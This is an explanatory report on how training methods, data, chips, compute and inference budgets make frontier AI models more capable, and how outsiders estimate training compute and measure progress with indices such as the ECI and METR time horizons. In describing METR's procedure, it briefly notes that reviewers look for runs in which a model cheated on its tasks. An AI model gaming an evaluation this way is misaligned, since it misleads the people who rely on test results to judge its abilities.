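# What makes frontier AI systems more capable: training methods, data, chips and compute, and how their contributions are estimated

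## How a frontier model is made and what can make it better

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The frontier models of 2026 are mostly large language models, which produce text and computer code piece by piece and can use tools, such as a web browser, to carry out long tasks. Such a model is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A developer starts with random values and trains the model by using a cluster of specialised chips to adjust them over weeks or months.

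The arithmetic used to train a model is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it does per second (FLOP/s). A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it, excluding experiments and failed runs. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. Over the same years, developers also found better methods, prepared better data and began to let finished models compute for longer before answering. Estimating how much each of these contributes is hard, and it helps to know first where each one enters the process of making a model.

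### From raw text to a working model

Few developers describe their training in enough detail to follow, but Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. Beam is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. It competes with other open-weight models rather than with the strongest closed ones, but its training follows the same broad stages, and the report gives numbers for them.

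The work begins with data. Reflection AI started with 245 billion web pages, some from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and some from commercial providers. Removing exact copies left 97 billion documents. Apart from general pages in other languages, which went through a separate process, these held 111 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Removing near-duplicates, which made up more than half of this text, left 52.7 trillion. Hand-tuned rules, on document length for example, cut that to 19.5 trillion, and small models trained to score quality cut it to 9.7 trillion, less than a tenth of the 111 trillion. The company then added source code, text in other languages and PDF documents, which a separate model transcribed on clusters of AI chips, and ended with 13.7 trillion distinct tokens. It trained the model on some of these more than once, for a total of 23.8 trillion.

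Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage. The model reads text and predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that follows. The program then slightly adjusts every parameter the model used, in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Nearly all the arithmetic is multiplication of large tables of numbers. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for any one token, a design known as mixture of experts, and the compute needed depends on this smaller number. Reflection AI counts six FLOP per active parameter per token, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 23.8 trillion tokens.

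The run took 21.9 days on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are graphics processing units (GPUs) that do very many multiplications at once. Google uses its own chips, called Tensor Processing Units, which its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists as the hardware for that model. Chips of any make run below full speed. In steady running, Beam's chips achieved 21% of their maximum FLOP/s, a share that engineers call utilisation. The run also had to recover from interruptions 103 times.

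Many developers now add a further stage called mid-training. The model is still trained to predict the next token, so the stage is best thought of as a late part of pre-training, but the data are closer to the intended use: long documents, whole code repositories, and worked problems with checked answers. For Beam, mid-training also extended the amount of text the model can take in at once to a million tokens. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) measured the effect of mid-training directly in one model, comparing versions with and without 500 billion tokens of it. After identical fine-tuning, the mid-trained version scored 3.8, 7.0 and 3.5 percentage points higher on three versions of SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems. The paper also notes that technical reports seldom explain how developers build the data for this stage.

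A model fresh from these stages continues text well but is not yet a good assistant. Post-training, which covers everything developers do to the model afterwards, makes it one. Reflection AI began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples to learn the format of conversations and tool calls. Next came reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The company kept nearly a million tasks from a pool of several million in mathematics, programming and similar fields, all with automatic checks. Roughly 10,500 GB300 chips produced more than 100 million attempts in about four weeks. For each chip adjusting the model's parameters, between 3.9 and 5.4 others were generating attempts.

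The RL campaign took roughly 290,000 chip-days, a little over twice the roughly 135,000 that pre-training took. The ratio in FLOP could be quite different, because generating text one token at a time usually leaves a chip's arithmetic units idle for more of the time than pre-training does. Still, counting only the pre-training of a model like Beam leaves out most of the chip-time.

Automatic checks can test whether code works but not whether an answer is helpful or tactful, so developers also use human feedback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one closed frontier model, mentions paid workers who choose between answers. Reflection AI calibrated reward models, which grade answers, to human judgements. It used these and other graders to train a second specialist version of Beam for safety, accuracy and helpfulness. It then combined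 the two specialists by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

Once a model is trained, each token of an answer requires another pass through its active parameters. This computation is called inference compute, and developers work hard to reduce its cost. Beam's parameters can be stored in less precise number formats, and a small companion model of 1.9 billion parameters predicts several tokens ahead so that the large model only has to check them. Users can also choose to use more inference compute by raising Beam's reasoning-effort setting. On a set of software-engineering tasks, Beam's score rose with effort up to the highest level that Reflection AI plotted. A model's capability therefore depends partly on how much inference compute it gets.

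### What a scaling law says

Before committing thousands of chips for weeks, developers use scaling laws to estimate the result. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or training compute. The error is usually the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Under such a law, each multiplication of compute by a fixed factor lowers the loss by a predictable but shrinking amount, and the loss approaches a floor that more compute cannot take it below.

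Reflection AI fitted such a law to a series of small models, with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and used it to predict the loss of the full-sized model, Beam. Beam's loss after pre-training matched the prediction, and the relationship held over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute.

A scaling law applies to only one training recipe, so a change in the method or the data gives a new curve. The law predicts loss, but that alone is not enough to predict whether the model will be able to repair software or plan an experiment.

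### The ways to raise capability

A developer can improve a model through six inputs. Three of them raise training compute, which is the number of chips multiplied by the FLOP/s each chip actually delivers and by the length of the run.

*More chips* have been the largest contributor to growth in training compute. Epoch AI attributes 40% of past growth among the top ten models, and 48% among the top five, to the number of chips.

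Newer chips do more FLOP per second, and usually more per dollar. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Higher utilisation also helps, because chips that spend less time waiting do more computation. Reflection AI shortened each step of Beam's pre-training by 10% by replacing one small routine that had interfered with communication between chips.

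*Longer runs.* According to Epoch AI, the time that frontier language models spend in training has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. This cannot go on for long, because a developer who waits can use better chips and methods. Runs of more than about nine months therefore stop making economic sense, and on trend frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. Epoch AI credits longer runs with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Its newer estimate, that compute grows 5 times a year, implies a share of about a fifth (log 1.4 divided by log 5, since factors that multiply are compared by their logarithms). The share can therefore differ depending on which years it covers.

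*Better methods* let a developer get more capability from the same compute. Methods include the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its parameters and the way RL assigns credit. The decision to train models to reason at length before answering was also, in a sense, an improvement in method.

*Better data* can also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. When Reflection AI replaced a widely used open-source quality filter for English web pages with its own, the resulting models reached a loss on general web text that would have taken 1.35 times as much compute with the old filter.

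*More inference compute* makes a finished model more capable without changing its parameters. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the underlying computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold.

These inputs are linked because better methods and data come from experiments, which need chips. Reflection AI required every change to Beam's pre-training recipe to succeed on the ladder of small models, and it reports on 318 separate post-training runs. The compute used for such experiments is called R&D compute, and it is not counted in the training compute of the model it improves.

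### Effective compute

To compare better software with more hardware one needs a common unit, and the filter example already contains it. Ask how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the new result, then divide by the compute actually used. The quotient is the efficiency gain. Epoch AI calls the yearly version of this gain software progress, counting better data as well as better algorithms, and sets out the definition that most of the literature shares:

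effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The gain is relative to the software of some base year. Suppose a developer trains this year's model with 5 times the compute of last year's, and better methods and data have cut the compute needed for any given capability to a third. The new model then has 5 × 3 = 15 times the effective compute of last year's. It should be about as capable as a model trained with last year's methods and data and 15 times last year's compute. The factor of 5 is the actual trend, but the factor of 3 is only illustrative, and estimates of its true value differ widely.

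The multiplication assumes that an efficiency gain is the same at every scale. On a plot of capability against compute, where each step in compute is a factor of ten, better software would then shift the whole line left by an equal distance, so the old and new lines would be parallel. If an improvement helps more in large runs than in small ones, the lines diverge, and the figure of 15 is right at only one scale. There is evidence that some important improvements do behave like this, so the assumption is one of the main things to test when estimating how much each factor contributed to progress.

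Distillation causes a different problem. A small model that trains on the outputs of a stronger one can match or nearly match it with far less compute of its own. This apparently enormous efficiency gain is real for a developer who is catching up, but it may be worth little to one at the frontier because, as Epoch AI points out, distillation does not let a developer spend the larger budget and reach a higher level than before.

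An efficiency gain is also hard to interpret or use without knowing what it was measured on. Reflection AI's factor of 1.35, for example, holds for general web text. The company used code and scientific text as controls and expected no change there, because only the English web data differed.

### Why outsiders have to estimate

Much of this has to be estimated because developers mostly do not publish their compute, data and methods, and lately they have published less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores major developers on 100 indicators, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data and training compute among the weakest areas. Part of the fall reflects stricter indicators, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) page shows that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI score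 zero for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size and architecture.

Anthropic's system card, for example, runs to more than 200 pages, nearly all of them about testing, with less than a page on training data and process. It lists the kinds of sources used (public web pages, private datasets and text from other models) and mentions cleaning and post-training, but doesn't give the parameter count, the number of tokens or the amount of compute.

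The law has changed this only a little. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms that the company trained on licensed data, user data and synthetic data as well as web pages. It gives the quantity as "more than 10 trillions tokens", which is the highest option on the form, so readers can't tell whether the model was trained on 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker lists 80 existing summaries and 46 models without one.

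The estimates therefore have to start from public evidence, such as test scores, chip sales, data centres and company spending, together with the occasional full report like Beam's. The analysis begins with capability, because there is nothing to explain until someone has measured how fast it is rising. It then turns to the inputs: the compute behind individual models, the performance of the chips, the number of chips and the money available to buy more. Next come how pre-training, RL and longer reasoning turn those inputs into capability, and how fast the software improves. After that, one can try to estimate how much each factor contributes, including any contribution from AI systems that now help with the research, and only then project the trends forward and consider what they mean for decisions about safety.

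## Measuring how fast capability is rising

Working out what drives progress requires a measure of capability that stays usable for several years, and no single benchmark does. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored by the share a model gets right, and it separates models only within a certain range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was far more capable. OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older and easier test. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years. Scores on any one benchmark therefore stay flat, climb steeply and go flat again, even if models improve at a constant pace.

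### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by linking benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them. Ho and colleagues, whose method it uses, give every model an ability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. The expected score is then

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The steepness sets how fast the score rises with ability around that point. It is higher for a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard than for one that mixes easy and hard tasks.

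A small invented example shows how the linking works. Fix benchmark A's difficulty at 0 and its steepness at 1, and suppose four models have these scores:

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| P | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Q | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| R | not tested | 88% | 3 |

The scores on A give O, P and Q abilities of 0, 1 and 2, since σ(0) = 0.50, σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(2) = 0.88. P and Q also took the harder benchmark B. Q scored 50% on it, so B's difficulty equals Q's ability, 2. P's ability is one unit lower and it scored 12%, which is σ(−2), so B's steepness must be 2. R scored 88% on B, so 2 × (C − 2) = 2, and R's ability C is 3. The scale therefore places R three units above O, even though they have no benchmark in common.

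Ho and colleagues used a program to search for all the values at once, choosing those that brought predicted scores closest to the 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The resulting abilities follow a fairly straight line over time. The calculation did not assume this trend, since it included neither release dates nor training compute.

A's two values had to be chosen arbitrarily in the example because scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. On this scale, GPT-5 nano, at 138.8, solved 8% of FrontierMath's problems, and GPT-5 mini, 3.2 points higher at 142.0, solved 19%.

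A single number cannot fully describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall ability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software problems, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it fits the index. Álvarez and Barry (2026) say in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian fit gives a range of values for each model's ability, with a probability attached to each value, rather than the single best value that the older kind of fit gives. Those probabilities can be used to estimate how likely it is that one model is really better than another, which is often in doubt at the frontier. For example, in Epoch AI's trend data, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores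 144.6 (90% interval 142.6 to 147.3), and OpenAI's o3, released about two weeks later, scores 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5).

Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results of the new fit depend on how Epoch AI treats perfect scores. This choice can matter because σ approaches 100% without reaching it. A perfect score would therefore imply infinite ability, so the modeller has to replace it with a slightly lower score. On a benchmark of steepness 1, using 99% puts the model's ability 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while using 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above.

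### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability with the 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with 50% probability.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then attempts each task six times, with tools, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally METR fits a curve to the results. With t for the human time and H for the horizon, it can be written

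probability of success = σ(β × (ln H − ln t))

This is the same curve the ECI uses, with ln H as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that the difficulty is a measured time. If β, the steepness, is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model works, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in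 two hours, because its human testers lack the background that someone on the job would have.

The difficulty of a task for AI does not rise evenly with the time it takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

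The human task times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the humans' failed attempts raises them by 28–47%. The horizons' doubling time, which matters more for explaining progress, changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that scales all the task times equally doesn't affect the growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

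### Why strong models are harder to measure

At the end of January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a human at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The larger set was barely enough to measure Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February. The model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes this wide range to the set having few very long tasks, and to the human times for those tasks more often being guesses.

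The curve shows that such a set provides little information about a very strong model. If β is 1 and all 31 long tasks take 16 hours, a model with a 64-hour horizon would complete 80% of them and a model with a 128-hour horizon 89%, a difference of about three tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

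METR's November assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that time horizons, the length of task models can finish, measured by how long it takes a person, double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year.

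Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks far longer than the old ones. Their lengths are estimates, because timing one person on a month-long task takes a month. The update also includes open-ended work, which a program cannot score. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's researchers found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week therefore describes performance on tasks with a checkable answer, not general skill.

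### The change of pace since 2024

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has since advanced by 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

Time horizons show a similar change. Cotra puts the long-run pace, from 2019 through 2025, at a little less than two doublings a year. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, not far from METR's 3.6. The two measures do not conflict, though they are not fully independent, because the conversion came from comparing them.

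Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether the acceleration is real. The study used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. The others included separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

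A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a less flexible one, so the researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. They fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its error on the following six months, then added one data point and repeated the process.

The pair of lines did best overall on three of the four measures. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. The pair had some advantage because the researchers knew in advance where to divide the data. Several curves that bend upwards also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact growth rate. There is strong evidence that progress sped up, but it is much less clear whether it is still speeding up.

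Unlike the other three measures, WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on. The other three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers have trained hardest. The acceleration may therefore be partly confined to such work. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the change, so the test might have missed a real acceleration.

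The uneven difficulty that Fithian describes in the horizon scale does not explain why horizons grew faster after reasoning models appeared, because frontier models had already crossed most of the easy stretch by then. Ho and colleagues convert ability (C) to horizon in minutes (H) with the formula H = e^(3.69C − 4.58), which puts GPT-4 of March 2023 at about 4 minutes and o1-mini at about 30. If anything, the easy stretch exaggerated growth in the earlier, slower period.

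The pace of progress may be rising further. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI, which *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes as above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. Adding 14 points a year to o1's score of 142.7 in December 2024 gives about 169 for November 2026, so Fable 5.2 is ahead by roughly five points, or four months of progress. Many individual scores have intervals of three to five points, so one record is weak evidence for a new trend. Companies also keep their own indices. METR estimates that progress on Anthropic's has accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

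### Where the measurements mislead

Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, which raises its score more than its general ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make these models look closer to the closed frontier than they are. Developers may also publish only their flattering results, so Epoch AI runs tests itself and uses independent leaderboards. A high score can still be a poor measure of how well a model does ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation tried six models on real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the ECI.

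Unequal inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering, is a more serious problem for estimating what each factor contributes. Ho and colleagues' results give Claude Opus 4 an ability of 2.26 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 2.22, but the older model could use 64,000 thinking tokens and the newer one only 16,000, so the small gap may understate the newer model's improvement. If later models use more thinking tokens during the tests, part of the upward trend of 14 points a year also comes from inference compute rather than better training. A fair comparison would hold the inference budget fixed or report scores at several budgets.

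Public charts also leave out models. METR publishes horizons only for public models, and not for all of them. In mid-2026 its list had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The delay between finishing a model and releasing it makes the measured frontier too low, but it distorts the slope only when the delay changes. If developers cut the delay from six months to two over a year, the public would see sixteen months of progress in twelve, and a true rate of 14 points a year would look like almost 19.

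The last error is to calculate percentage growth from index scores. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 16% higher than GPT-5's 150, but that does not make it 16% more capable, because the index's zero point and unit are arbitrary. In the earlier example with invented models, R's ability was three times P's. If we multiply every ability and difficulty by 10, add 100 to each, and divide every steepness by 10, all the predicted scores stay the same, but R's ability is now 130 and P's is 110, a difference of 18%.

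Comparing two slopes on the same index is safer, because rescaling the index changes both by the same factor, so the ratio of 14 to 6 points a year stays at about 2.3. The comparison still assumes that a ten-point gain means as much at 140 as at 100, which depends on the curve that Epoch AI chose. To convert 14 points a year into growth in compute, researchers must first work out how many points models have gained for each tenfold increase in training compute. This takes a set of models whose training compute is known or can be estimated.

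## Estimating the compute behind a single model

Researchers estimate a model's training compute either from the number of operations that training requires or from the number of chips used and how long they ran. Both methods are simple multiplication and work well when a developer publishes the inputs. Most frontier developers don't, so outsiders have to guess some inputs, and their estimates can be off by a factor of ten or more.

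### Counting operations

For language models the usual formula is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains the 6. In the forward pass, which ends in a prediction, each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The training program then works backwards through the network. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that it can adjust them, and on the layer's input, so that it can continue to the previous layer. Each of these two calculations takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter, for a total of 6. Adjusting the parameters takes almost no compute by comparison, because the program does it only once per large batch of tokens.

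The formula leaves out most of the compute used for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. That compute grows with the length of the text. Reflection AI estimates that the omitted part was about 2% of the total for Beam's pre-training, which used sequences of 16,384 tokens.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the inputs for an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its pre-training compute was therefore 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹², or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

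The most serious mistake here is to use total parameters instead of active ones. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and trained on 33 trillion tokens. The active count gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and using the total would make the estimate 33 times too high. A model's total size is a poor guide to its training compute. *UberWeb* (2026) lists estimates for open models of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen3-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters, and 1.3 × 10²⁴ for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion. Trinity Large used less compute because only 13 billion of its parameters are active and it trained on less than half as many tokens.

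Tokens repeated during training count each time. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, including repeats, so using its 13.7 trillion distinct tokens instead would make the compute estimate 42% too low.

### Counting chips

The hardware method uses different inputs:

training compute ≈ number of chips × running time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, on a cluster of 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which comes to about 54 days. An H800 can do at most about 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. DeepSeek-V3's report gives no utilisation in its account of costs, but the operation count makes it possible to work backwards. At full speed the chips would have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the training needed 3.3 × 10²⁴, so utilisation was about 35%. The same calculation for Beam gives a very different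 result:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 23.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 23.8 trillion |
| FLOP, by counting operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours | 2.66 million (H800) | 3.23 million (GB300) |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip, BF16 | 989 trillion | 2,250 trillion |
| FLOP at full speed | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 26 × 10²⁴ |
| Implied utilisation | 35% | 13% |

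Beam's utilisation of 13% is lower than the 21% its chips reached in steady running because it covers the whole 21.9 days. After each restart, the chips took about half an hour to get back to 90% of their normal speed, which lowered the average over all executed steps to 18%. Steps that contributed to the final model took up 77% of the elapsed time. The rest went to failures, repeated work and 1.7 days in which Reflection AI used the cluster for something else. Multiplying the number of chips, the elapsed time, the peak speed per chip, 18% and 77% gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 8% above the operation count. This checks the bookkeeping more than it independently tests the estimate, because Reflection AI calculates utilisation with the same six-FLOP rule.

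An outsider would have guessed a utilization higher than Beam's 13%, because Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of models, gives 30–50% as typical of large training runs. That range would put Beam's training compute between 7.8 × 10²⁴ and 13 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 2.3 to 3.9 times too high. The risk of such errors is the main reason Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

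### Why utilisation varies

Chips fall short of their peak speed because they wait for data, either from their own memory or from other chips. A mixture-of-experts model makes this worse, because it sends each token to only a few blocks of parameters, called experts, which are often on different chips. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compared small models that matched in size, languages and length of training. Average utilisation fell from 35.7% with one expert to 22.0% with 32, and the 32-expert models took 1.69 times as many chip-hours.

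DeepSeek-V3's 35% utilisation looks surprisingly high for a model that is also a mixture of experts. This is partly because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit format in which the H800's peak speed is twice the one used to calculate that figure. Measured against the FP8 peak, utilisation was about 17%, not far above Beam's 13%.

The choice of peak speed can therefore double or halve an estimate. Manufacturers often also quote a peak, usually twice the normal one, that applies only when many of the numbers are zero, which is not the case in ordinary training. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical model whose developers reported the chip and the training time but not the number format, which leaves a fourfold uncertainty. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so doing the same training faster in an 8-bit format does not change the compute figure.

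### What the usual count leaves out

Both calculations above cover only pre-training. For older models, later training added little to the total. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours, and *mSFT* (2026) calculates that post-training made up 0.3–0.5% of the FLOP for the three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For Beam, by contrast, reinforcement learning (RL) took more than twice as many chip-days as pre-training.

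Converting those chip-days into FLOP is hard because utilisation in RL can be extremely low. *RSIMed* (2026), a paper on a 27-billion-parameter medical model, reports a small RL run that took 887 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s and used 2.75 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a quarter of which ran on a separate server. Utilisation on the B200s was therefore about 3%. Beam's RL used about half as much compute as its pre-training if it also ran at 3% utilisation, or 2.2 times as much if it matched the 13% of pre-training.

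Counting operations gives an even lower figure. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes another 6, so RL takes about 8. Beam's median attempt lasted about 12 minutes. Assuming 50 tokens a second, that is 36,000 tokens, and 100 million such attempts would take 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of pre-training. The plausible range for Beam's RL runs from a fifth of pre-training to more than twice as much, even though Reflection AI disclosed far more than most developers do.

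Generating synthetic data also takes compute. Suppose a model with 200 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to write 5 trillion tokens of training text for a smaller model. If the smaller model has 10 billion active parameters and trains on this text plus 10 trillion other tokens, its own training takes only 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the usual count leaves out more than two-thirds of the total. Training the larger model took additional compute, and Epoch AI treats whether to count that too as an open question.

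The same problem arises with distillation. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the DeepSeek-R1 series, and the 2.788 million GPU hours don't include that model's training. They also exclude earlier research and experiments. The $5.6 million cost leaves out the same things, because it is those hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour. For DeepSeek-V4, the company trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, each with its own RL, and then distilled them into one model.

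When a student model is trained on the outputs of a teacher model, whether to count the teacher's compute depends on the purpose of the estimate. A developer that already has a strong teacher needs only the extra compute to train the student. But an estimate meant to explain why frontier models have improved should include the teacher's compute, because leaving it out would credit better methods with a gain that came from compute.

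Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers must count the compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning as well as pre-training, according to the trade news site PPC Land. It also reports that estimates must be accurate to within 30% and that extra duties apply above 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4's larger model, at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training alone, would exceed that threshold if the other compute that must be counted added just over 3%.

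### Models that disclose nothing

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision, none of them for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It had to rely on indirect evidence for the other 24.

*Cluster size and duration.* Epoch AI estimates, partly from satellite images of a data centre in Arizona, that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 has the same peak BF16 speed as an H800. At 30–50% utilisation, the lowest values give 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the highest give 7 × 10²⁶, nearly eight times as much. The realistic range is somewhat narrower because chip count, duration and utilisation are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges.

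Compute can also be estimated from statements about cost. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI infers 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. As a rough illustration, $30 million rents 15 million H100-hours at $2 an hour, which provide 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

A model's price per token gives an upper limit on its number of active parameters, because a developer that wants to make money will not charge less than the computation costs. Suppose a developer charges $1 per million input tokens and pays $3 an hour for an H100 that runs at 40% utilisation. A dollar then buys 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the model can have at most about 240 billion active parameters. If three-quarters of the price is profit, the model has only about 60 billion. The limit doubles if the developer uses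 8-bit arithmetic.

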